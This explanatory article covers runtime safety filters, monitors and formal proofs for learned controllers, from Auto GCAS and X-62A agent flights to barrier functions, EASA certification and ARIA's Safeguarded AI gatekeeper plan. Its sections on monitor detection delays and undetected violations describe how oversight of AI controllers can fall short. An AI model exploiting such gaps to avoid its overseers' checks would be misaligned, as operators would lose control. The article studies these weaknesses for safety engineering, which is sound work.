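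Fighter aircraft already carry a safety filter for human pilots. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g over Arizona. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) recount in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor radioed the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

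Auto GCAS combines GPS with a digital map of the terrain. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began, and takes over when that path, plus a buffer, meets the ground. It always recovers by rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5 g.

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, credited it with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, most recently in July 2020. Lockheed Martin's undated page *Auto GCAS* lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.

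The designers ranked preventing collisions third among the requirements, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere". The system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, for example, and the pilot can switch it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch it off. To find out when a recovery would feel unnecessary, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. Based on the results, they decided that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid a crash.

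Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that one test programme included 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries. These tests are not a mathematical proof. By the rule of three, even 1,600 independent recoveries without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 0.2 per cent.

### Learned agents in the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight software. In 2023, learned agents flew it in dogfights against human-piloted F-16s, coming as close as 2,000 feet and reaching speeds of 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that safety pilots on board could disengage the agent but never had to during the dogfights.

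The agents had learned from billions of simulations. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, those simulations did not include the aircraft's structural limits, so an agent could win with a manoeuvre that would break a real F-16. The team added the limits before the live flights.

The programme made 21 test flights. Even if these flights were independent and none needed an intervention, the true intervention rate could be as high as 13 per cent per flight, so the safety pilots were an essential part of the safety case. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses a hypothetical flight test of a neural network that also stays within a reduced range of flight conditions, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover the aircraft.

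In April 2026 an AI agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades, aligns human researchers with* describes a parallel programme that tested safety rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by its operators. Neither account mentions a proof about the agents or the rules.

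### Why a filter can be easier to verify

*Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (Collins Aerospace, 2020) begins its case for a filter with aviation software standards, which require developers to show that a program has no unintended functions. Developers normally do this by tracing each piece of code to a requirement, but no part of a neural network's code can be traced this way.

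A filter's proof doesn't depend on the network's size, and Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat it when they retrain the network. In contrast, the proofs for ACAS Xu and the quadrotor apply only to particular networks. Hobbs and colleagues still recommend having some confidence in the controller itself, because a filter is meant to add to that confidence rather than replace it.

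### Simplex: switching to a backup

The *Simplex architecture* has a primary controller, a simpler backup controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The primary controller can be a neural network or a human pilot. Auto GCAS is an example, and its backup controller rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

For example, suppose a learned controller chooses the acceleration of a car driving towards a wall. The car can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared, so at v metres per second it needs v²/10 metres to stop. A state is *recoverable* if the distance d to the wall is at least v²/10 metres. Ten times a second, the monitor calculates what the car's distance and speed would be at the next check under the requested acceleration. If that state is recoverable, the car applies the requested acceleration. Otherwise the backup brakes as hard as it can.

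Suppose the car is 11.5 metres from the wall, moving at 10 metres per second, and the network keeps requesting an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. After a tenth of a second, the car would be 10.49 metres away at 10.2 metres per second and would need 10.40 metres to stop, so the monitor allows the request. A second such step would leave the car 9.46 metres from the wall and needing 10.82 metres to stop, so the backup takes over before that step. If the backup stays in control, the car stops 9 centimetres from the wall.

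As in the cruise control proof, safety follows from an invariant. The requests that the monitor allows and full braking both keep the car in recoverable states, so a car that starts in a recoverable state never hits the wall, whatever the network requests.

For an aircraft, the recoverable states may have no simple formula. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre and check that it ends in a small set of states already known to be safe, such as circling at a constant height. If the backup controller later fails to find a new safe path, the aircraft can follow the last one that passed the check. The simulation covers only selected moments, so a strict proof must also bound the aircraft's motion between them.

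Switching can also be abrupt. If the primary controller regains control as soon as the state is safe again, the two controllers may alternate rapidly. Auto GCAS avoids this by keeping control until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

### Shields: computing the permitted actions in advance

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh and colleagues (2018) compute a filter, which they call a *shield*, from a temporal logic formula and a finite model of the environment. The shield can either give the learned controller a list of safe actions to choose from or correct an unsafe action after the controller has chosen it.

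Take a robot on a 3-by-3 grid, with a charger in the top left corner and a stairwell in the centre. Its battery holds six units, and each move to a neighbouring cell uses one. The robot is stranded if the battery runs out away from the charger. The requirement is

**always** ( **not** stairwell **and not** stranded )

A state consists of a cell and a battery level. There are 43 states that don't yet violate the formula: one at the charger, where the battery is always full, and six for each of the seven other open cells. The program removes every state from which no move leads to a remaining state, and repeats this until nothing changes:

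1. With one unit left, the robot is doomed if the charger is two or more moves away. This removes five states.
2. With two units left, it is doomed if the charger is three or more moves away. This removes three states.
3. With three units left, it is doomed in the corner opposite the charger, four moves away. This removes one state.

The shield allows only moves that lead to one of the 34 remaining states. Suppose the robot has made three moves towards the far corner and has three units left. A fourth move in that direction would not violate the formula, but it would leave the robot four moves from the charger with only two units. The shield blocks that move, so the robot has to turn back.

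If the environment is unpredictable, the shield must account for every possible outcome. Suppose a move sometimes uses two units of battery instead of one. The robot must then reserve two units for every move back to the charger, so the shield never lets it go further than the cells next to the charger, which makes it safe but almost useless. A shield that accepts a small risk could allow longer trips, but it would require the probabilities of each level of battery use.

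The calculation is exact for the grid, but for a drone or an aircraft, engineers would first have to build a finite abstraction, which is practical only when the system has few state variables.

### Control barrier functions: changing the action as little as possible

A *control barrier function* h is positive or zero in the states considered safe. The filter allows h to fall, but only slowly when it is close to zero:

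rate of change of h ≥ −α h

Here α is a positive constant. If h starts above zero, this inequality prevents h from falling faster than exponential decay, so h never becomes negative.

For many machines, the rate of change of h depends linearly on the action u. The filter can then find the nearest permitted action by solving a *quadratic program*:

minimise ‖u − u_requested‖², subject to rate of change of h ≥ −α h, with u within the actuator limits

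The barrier certificates for the pendulum proved that one fixed policy was safe. A control barrier function instead identifies the safe actions in each state, so it works with any policy.

For the car, the distance to the wall does not work directly as a barrier function, because its rate of change depends on the speed and not on the acceleration that the filter controls. The distance left over after full braking does work:

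h = d − v²/10

With acceleration a, h changes at a rate of −v − va/5. The inequality then becomes

a ≤ 5 ( αh/v − 1 )

For α = 0.5 per second and a speed of 10 metres per second, the limits are:

| Distance to wall | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 40 m | 5 m/s² |
| 30 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 20 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

If the network outputs an acceleration of 2 at 20 metres, the filter brakes at 2.5 instead. If the network is already braking at 3, the filter changes nothing. While h is at least zero, the inequality never requires braking harder than 5, so the program always has a solution within the brakes' limits.

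This filter intervenes earlier but more gently than Simplex. With α = 0.5, it prevents the car from holding a steady 10 metres per second within 30 metres of the wall. With α = 2, this distance falls to 15 metres, but the car brakes more abruptly.

### A barrier filter on a fighter jet

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a related filter on the X-62A in September 2024 and describe the test in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. They believe the test was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. A human pilot, not a learned agent, deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force.

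The filter, called Guardrails, simulates a backup manoeuvre, a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. It then calculates h from how close the simulated path comes to the limits. Instead of solving a quadratic program, it blends two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

Far from the limits, λ is close to zero and the pilot has almost full control, but λ reaches 1 at h = 0, where the backup takes over completely. The constant β sets how early the filter intervenes. This method needs no derivatives of h, which take a lot of computation for a model with many variables.

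Singletary and colleagues report success at all 14 test points. The aircraft stayed between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to push through both. However, the measured g-force exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g. Guardrails had limited the commanded g-force, and the aircraft's response overshot the command.

The mathematical guarantee covers a model with eight state variables that treats the aircraft as a point mass at constant airspeed and ignores wind. In this model, the g-force cannot overshoot. The flight tests provide evidence that the guarantee approximately holds for the real aircraft, but they are not part of the proof.

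An earlier study, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), combined a barrier filter with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

| System | Pilot | What was proved | What was tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | human | no proof reported | about 1,600 automatic recoveries in one programme |
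| X-62A dogfights, 2023 | learned agents | no proof reported | 21 flights, with safety pilots |
| X-62A intercepts, 2026 | learned agent | no proof reported | 27 intercepts over eight flights |
| Guardrails, 2024 | human | filter, on a simplified model | 14 test points in flight |
| Barrier filter, 2024 study | neural network | filter, on a simplified model | simulation of the X-62A |

None of these cases combines a learned pilot in real flight with a filter that has a published proof.

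### What the filter depends on

Designing a valid barrier function by hand takes great effort and some luck, according to Dawson, Gao and Fan's *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022). Automatic searches for one have the same limits as searches for barrier certificates. If the function h is a neural network, for example, a verifier has to show that every state with h ≥ 0 has a permitted action, which can require a fine mesh of the state space. Simulating a backup manoeuvre avoids this search, but the simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

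A safety filter can fail if the actuators are weaker than it assumes. On a wet road, the car might brake at only 3 metres per second squared instead of 5. If the filter starts full braking when the car is 10 metres from the wall and moving at 10 metres per second, the car will then hit it at 6.3 metres per second. Engineers can design for the weakest plausible braking, but the filter will then intervene earlier than necessary on a dry road.

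A safety filter has to allow for errors in its estimate of the state. If the measured distance could be wrong by 1 metre and the speed by 0.5 metres per second, the car needs about 2 metres of extra margin at 10 metres per second. For a camera-based system like TaxiNet, there may be no reliable bound on the error. A filter that used TaxiNet's estimates would have the same errors, so the filter would need a separate sensor.

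AFRL faced a similar problem when it extended Auto GCAS to prevent collisions between aircraft. Before flight tests planned for 2022, it reported that the software was ready but that the aircraft lacked a suitable encrypted data link for sharing their positions and speeds.

A safety filter can degrade performance. Guardrails intervened relatively far from the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against the limit. A stronger backup response could reduce the bobbing but would give the pilot less control. A filter can also cause deadlock. A robot may stop short of a goal behind an obstacle if every safe action leads away from the goal, though a planner that looks further ahead could find a way round.

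Separate filters can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that handles the most urgent danger first, so an aircraft might avoid the ground by crossing into forbidden airspace. A combined filter could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

Andrew Clark claimed in a 2021 paper that, for some stochastic systems, a barrier condition on the average change in h guarantees safety with probability one. Clark and Fan (2023) refuted this in *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold*.

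Suppose, for example, that h moves up and down at random, with an average change of zero. The condition holds wherever h is at least zero, because the average change is then never less than −αh. But h eventually falls below zero with probability one, like the casino gambler's fortune in a fair game. A different kind of barrier function, which grows without limit near the boundary, does give the guarantee, as So and colleagues proved. However, it may require unlimited control force, which no real machine has. A bound on the probability of failure over a fixed time, like the one for the pendulum, is often the most that engineers can prove.

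A filter can also supervise a robot that takes its instructions from a language or vision-language model, because it checks only the resulting actions. SanDRA applies the same principle to a language model's driving decisions. However, a filter can enforce only requirements it can measure. A barrier function could keep the robot's arm 30 centimetres away from people, but it could not stop the robot from pouring bleach into a drinking glass unless another component recognised the bleach. If that component is also a learned model, the guarantee holds only when its answer is correct.

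### Monitoring a certificate during operation

A filter's proof can become invalid if the machine or its surroundings change. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting this with the kind of certificate used for the pendulum and the patrolling robot. The value of this kind of certificate must fall on average, or at least not rise too much. A single rise may be due to chance, so the monitor has to collect evidence over many steps.

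The monitor tests the certificate by placing imaginary bets that it is wrong. It starts with a wealth of 1, stakes part of it at each step, and raises an alarm if the wealth reaches 20. If the certificate's condition holds, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the wealth is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 5 per cent.

In one of their examples, a robot climbs a hill and slips backwards at some steps. The certificate allows a slip probability of one quarter. With a stake of one half, each slip multiplies the monitor's wealth by 1.375 and each forward step multiplies it by 0.875. At the allowed slip probability, the average multiplier is 1. If the slip probability rises to one half, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 32 steps. If it rises only to 0.3, reaching 20 takes about 470 steps, even with the best constant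 stake.

The 5 per cent limit on false alarms covers the whole life of the machine, however long it runs. But there is no similar limit on missed violations, as tests on changed systems showed. Each row below covers 50 runs:

| Change to the system | Detected using all past data equally | Detected using data from nearby states |
|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 0 | 50 |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 0 | 50 |
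| Water tanks, weaker disturbance | 0 | 0 |
| Water tanks, stronger disturbance | 0 | 34 |
| Linear controller, 5% weaker | 19 | 16 |
| Linear controller, 20% weaker | 50 | 50 |

Giving more weight to data from nearby states helps when the certificate fails only in certain places, because data from elsewhere would otherwise hide the failure. It did not help with the controller that was 5 per cent weaker, because the condition failed at every step and the effect was too small to distinguish reliably from noise.

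Giacobbe and colleagues also tested 16 pairs of learned controllers and certificates from Badings and colleagues' work on logarithmic certificates. When the dynamics were changed and the monitors tested only whether the certificate was rising on average, the monitor that favoured nearby states raised an alarm in 43 per cent of runs, compared with 11 per cent for the monitor that weighted all data equally.

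Detection can also be slow. With a 12 per cent heating loss, the median delay was 732 observations, which at ten observations a second would be over a minute, far too long for an aircraft in a dive. An alarm also does not correct the machine's behaviour. Giacobbe and colleagues leave to future work the design of shields that respond to alarms, so for now an engineer must decide in advance how the machine should respond.

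## Proof as a basis for approval: an aviation study and a British research programme

The learned agents in the X-62A flew under test rules, with safety pilots on board. Before an airliner can carry a learned component, its manufacturer has to convince a regulator that the component is safe. For ordinary flight software, most of the evidence comes from tests and a documented development process. Since 2011, DO-333, a supplement to the main software standard, has also let developers use formal proofs as evidence.

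Tests of critical flight software must exercise every part of the program, which helps to expose code that no requirement explains. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, points out that a neural network passes this check too easily. The program consists of a few loops of multiplication and addition, so a single input can run nearly all of it. Running every line reveals little about the weights, which the network's behaviour depends on.

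### A network that predicts wear

Cofer's employer, the equipment maker Collins Aerospace, worked with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to find out whether formal methods could supply some of the missing evidence. They published their study, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), in April 2023. *Learning assurance* is EASA's term for evidence that the data and the training have produced a suitable model.

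The aviation study's example was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. According to EASA, the estimates are for maintenance on the ground. The network therefore controls nothing, so a proof about it needs no model of an aircraft's motion and is much easier than a proof about a network that flies the aircraft.

Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, turned the requirements for this estimator into formulas. One requirement is stability, which here means that a small change in the measurements must not change the estimate much. With f for the network and x̂ for a recorded set of measurements, it has the form

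if every measurement in x is within δ of its value in x̂, then |f(x) − f(x̂)| ≤ ε

Another is monotonicity, which means roughly that stronger signs of wear must not raise the predicted life.

Neither property ensures that the estimate is accurate. A network that always predicted 500 hours would satisfy both, so engineers still have to compare a network's predictions with the known lifetimes of bearings.

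Stability would ideally hold around every possible input, but Kirov and colleagues checked it only around the points of the test dataset, which existing tools can handle more efficiently. They first used abstract interpretation, which encloses all the outputs a network could produce for a range of inputs. This method can prove a property but may be too imprecise to settle it, so they also used simulation to search for violations.

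Proofs around test points cover very little of the input space. Suppose the input consists of 100 numbers between 0 and 1, and each proof lets every number vary by 0.01 in either direction. A million such proofs would cover about 10⁻¹⁶⁴ of the possible inputs. A real bearing would never produce most of the remaining inputs, so the practical value of the proofs depends on how many future measurements fall inside the proved regions. Kirov and colleagues left evidence on this, and bounds on the error, to future work.

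EASA concluded that formal methods can help assess a network's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour, but that the tools need further development before they can handle larger models. The study used statistical methods to check the quality of the data.

### What a regulator could accept

Collins proposed formal methods as a *means of compliance*, a way for a manufacturer to show that it has met a certification objective. Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) cite EASA's guidance among the documents that advocate this use.

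Cofer suggests starting with two groups of networks. The first is networks whose failure would have only minor effects. For these, ordinary testing against requirements might be nearly enough, with some added information about the training data and the network's design. The second is networks whose failure could be serious. These should have only a few well-defined numerical inputs, such as sensor readings with known limits, and their developers would have to justify the claim that they have no unintended behaviour, using formal methods, conventional mathematics or extremely dense test data.

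ACAS Xu, with its five inputs, fits the second description, but a network that uses a camera to land an aircraft does not. Cofer notes that simple networks of this kind often replace existing programs to save memory or computing time. Neural networks are especially good at perception, which is also the hardest task to verify. Proof is therefore most practical for the simple networks, which aviation needs least because conventional programs can often do the same job.

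Even so, formal verification can find faults in simple networks. Cofer describes an analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network with the verifier Marabou. The analysis confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but found that it does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

EASA's guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not yet learned controllers that fly unsupervised. ForMuLA also contributed to MLEAP, a research project on approving machine learning that EASA launched in May 2022. MLEAP's three test cases were drone collision avoidance, visual inspection for maintenance, and transcription of air traffic control speech. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI. But Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning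 Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, reports that there are still no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives for defining operating conditions.

The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been drafting a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, ARP6983/ED-324. In the 2023 outline that Cofer presents, developers first verify the trained model, then show that the version installed on the aircraft preserves its properties. The second step matters because rounding can invalidate a proof that assumes exact arithmetic. A regulator also has to trust the verifier. In the verifier competition that Ladner and colleagues organise, a wrong answer loses 150 points and a correct one earns 10, but a manufacturer still needs evidence that its own result is correct.

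### Safeguarded AI

ForMuLA added proofs to an existing approval process. David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed making proof a condition for using powerful AI at all in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their proposal has three components:

- a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
- a *specification*, which defines the acceptable effects;
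- a *verifier*, which checks a proof that the AI's output meets the specification in the world model.

Suppose an AI designs a controller for batteries on an electricity grid. The world model describes how the grid's frequency responds to power flows, including possible changes in demand and wind. The specification might require the frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz with a stated probability. The AI submits the controller with a proof, which could be a supermartingale certificate like the pendulum's. If the verifier accepts the proof, operators can use the controller, with a monitor to check that the grid still behaves as the model predicts and a backup controller to take over if it does not.

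The guarantee depends on the world model, the specification and the verifier, but not on trusting the AI that designed the controller. As in the learner–verifier loop, a poor design wastes time but cannot pass the check.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, started its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to develop this approach, with Dalrymple as director. The original plan included building the mathematical tools, training AI systems to use them, and demonstrating the results in business and safety-critical work. The programme's organisers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind such a "gatekeeper".

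### The change of course

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of its Safeguarded AI programme that would have trained specialised AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected, so many of the abilities the programme wanted would probably arrive anyway. Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple thought the programme would more likely than not select no team for this work.

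ARIA also widened the programme's aim from the control of physical systems to mathematical assurance in general, including the verification of software and hardware. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for connections that once ran on dedicated wires, and more capable AI makes those connections easier to attack. Dalrymple argued that the programme needed earlier results because AI was speeding up change, and that work on information technology produces feedback sooner.

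In the second programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, gives another reason for the change. She considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It has redirected the £18 million intended for AI training to its tools. Physical control systems remain a later goal, although the programme is due to end in late 2027.

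Ammann cites an earlier American programme, HACMS, as evidence that verified software can work outside the laboratory. Its verified components, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

The change moves the first demonstrations to software, where a mathematical model can match the real system far more closely than it can for physical systems. Success in software would therefore not show that the original plan works for a power grid. Neither Dalrymple nor Ammann attributes the change to a failure to model physical systems.

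### Can the model be good enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs can at best guarantee how AI behaves in a rough approximation of the physical world. Proponents of formal verification agree that any guarantee is relative to a model, but disagree with Dickson about whether such models can be good enough to rely on.

One reply is that a model need not predict exactly what will happen, as long as what happens is among the possibilities it includes. The programme's planned modelling language therefore allows ranges of probabilities, as an interval MDP does, and also uncertainty that cannot be given a probability.

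The car with a safety filter illustrates this trade-off. From 10 metres per second, it needs 10 metres to stop on a dry road. On ice, its brakes might slow it by only 1 metre per second squared, and it would need 50 metres. If an engineer allows for ice, the proof is valid but the car is almost unusable in traffic. The engineer can get a better car by leaving ice out, but the proof then fails in winter. Choosing between these options requires knowledge of roads and weather, which the proof does not provide.

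Proponents also rely on the monitor and the backup controller to catch such failures. But the tests of certificate monitors showed that detection may take hundreds of observations and that some changes go undetected. The backup controller also needs its own model, and it may have no safe action left if the car detects ice only when it brakes.

The objection is weaker for machines that engineers designed and have measured for decades, which may include parts of a power grid. It is much stronger for a question like whether a new molecule will harm people. Nobody has a model of the human body that could answer this, and a model broad enough to include every plausible reaction would probably allow for harm from almost any molecule, so the verifier would reject nearly all of them.

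### Can the specification be good enough?

A specification can also leave out something important. A battery controller that keeps the grid's frequency within limits might wear the batteries out in a year, or protect the frequency by cutting off power to a hospital. A valid proof would not rule out either problem unless the specification covered it.

One of Ammann's examples of a specification compares the AI's actions with doing nothing. It could have the form

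P( harm if the AI acts ) ≤ P( harm if nothing is done ) + δ

Comparing the risk with and without the controller avoids rejecting it because of a storm that would have caused a blackout anyway. If the risk of a blackout is 2 per cent a year without the controller and the permitted increase, δ, is 0.1 percentage points, the controller may raise the risk to at most 2.1 per cent. The comparison requires a model of both cases, and someone still has to define harm and choose δ.

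Ammann accepts that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on specifications and assumptions, which people have to check. The programme is funding tools that search for hidden assumptions and unusual cases, and research on how the people affected could help decide which risks are acceptable. This work could improve specifications, but no proof can show that a specification includes everything people care about.

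A specification for a narrow task may not need to cover everything that matters. The requirement that an aircraft stay above the ground is useful even though it leaves out most of what makes a good flight. The gatekeeper plan was more ambitious because it applied to powerful AI in general, whose possible harms are much harder to list.

### Proofs written by language models

Formal verification used to take years of expert work. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) give the example of seL4, whose specification alone took years of work for roughly 8,700 lines of code.

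Language models have quickly changed this. In one project that Lean (2026) describes, the computer scientist Ilya Sergey used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to verify a safety check in a programming language. The work took 27 working days instead of an estimated five to six months. Sergey still had to supply the new proof strategies.

A much larger result followed in October 2026, when Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a formal-methods company.

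The libraries already had *fuzz tests*, which run a program on many varied inputs to check for crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into theorems. Each theorem states that for every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

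Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant whose *kernel*, a small program, checked every step. The proofs cover 239 entry points and took a few weeks. They total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's report (2026). The proof for one program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, so some of the proofs apply to repaired code.

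These theorems rule out crashes, but a library that always returned the wrong answer without crashing could satisfy them. They also rely on models of the RISC-V processor and of Linux, and assume that each program runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory. Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that these models still need checking, and that people should say which properties of a program they have verified instead of calling the whole program verified.

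Verifying compiled code removes the compiler as a source of error, because the theorem concerns the instructions that the processor runs. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a similar proof for a program on x86, a processor family that is harder to model but much more widely used.

### When the language model also writes the theorem

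Rocq's kernel can reject a faulty proof, but it cannot check whether the theorem is the right one. Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which a language model had to formalise the mistaken claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model's version required x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the "if" part was never true and the statement could be proved despite the error. The traffic rule had the same weakness during a cut-in, when its condition was false and so it placed no limit on the car.

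A world model could fail in the same way. If its assumptions contradicted one another, an AI could prove any controller safe. Engineers can guard against this by finding at least one realistic run that satisfies all the assumptions, but a model can pass that check and still be wrong.

In another of Tolmach and Klaus's examples, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how Etcd, a distributed database, keeps its copies consistent. Claude essentially reproduced a textbook version of the algorithm, which had little to do with Etcd's code. Formal models written by leading language models scored nearly 100 per cent for correct syntax but only about 46 per cent for agreement with the real systems.

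Anthropic and Theorem largely avoided this problem. They took their requirements from existing tests, and what they had to verify was already an exact list of instructions whose effects a published standard defines. A drone's designers have no exact description of the wind, so they have to model it from measurements and make the assumptions that guarantees from data require.

### Was effort the obstacle?

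Effort was clearly a major obstacle for the libraries, since a result of this size became possible within weeks once proofs took less effort. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a case where effort was closer to being the only obstacle. Claude produced a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, writing 13 million lines. The theorem can be stated in one line, and mathematicians agree on what it means, so almost all the work was in the proof.

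Some physical systems also need more expert effort than they get. The proofs for cars and VerticalCAS required a control envelope that someone had already proved safe, and for many machines nobody has proved one. A language model could propose envelopes, prove them safe and repair the proofs when the design changes. It might also find structure that lets engineers split a large system into smaller ones.

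The computation needed to check a certificate is a separate obstacle. Ammann expects neural certificates to take far less computation to check than to find. This is true of a written proof, which the kernel can check line by line, but it is less clear for a neural certificate over continuous states, because checking it can require a fine mesh, as it did for the pendulum. A better proof-writer does not remove that computation unless it finds a certificate with a simple formula or a way to avoid the mesh.

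Even if proofs took less work, engineers would lack some measurements, such as TaxiNet's error rate in fog. A language model could help them test more models and find the assumptions that matter most, but they would still have to collect the images needed for those measurements.
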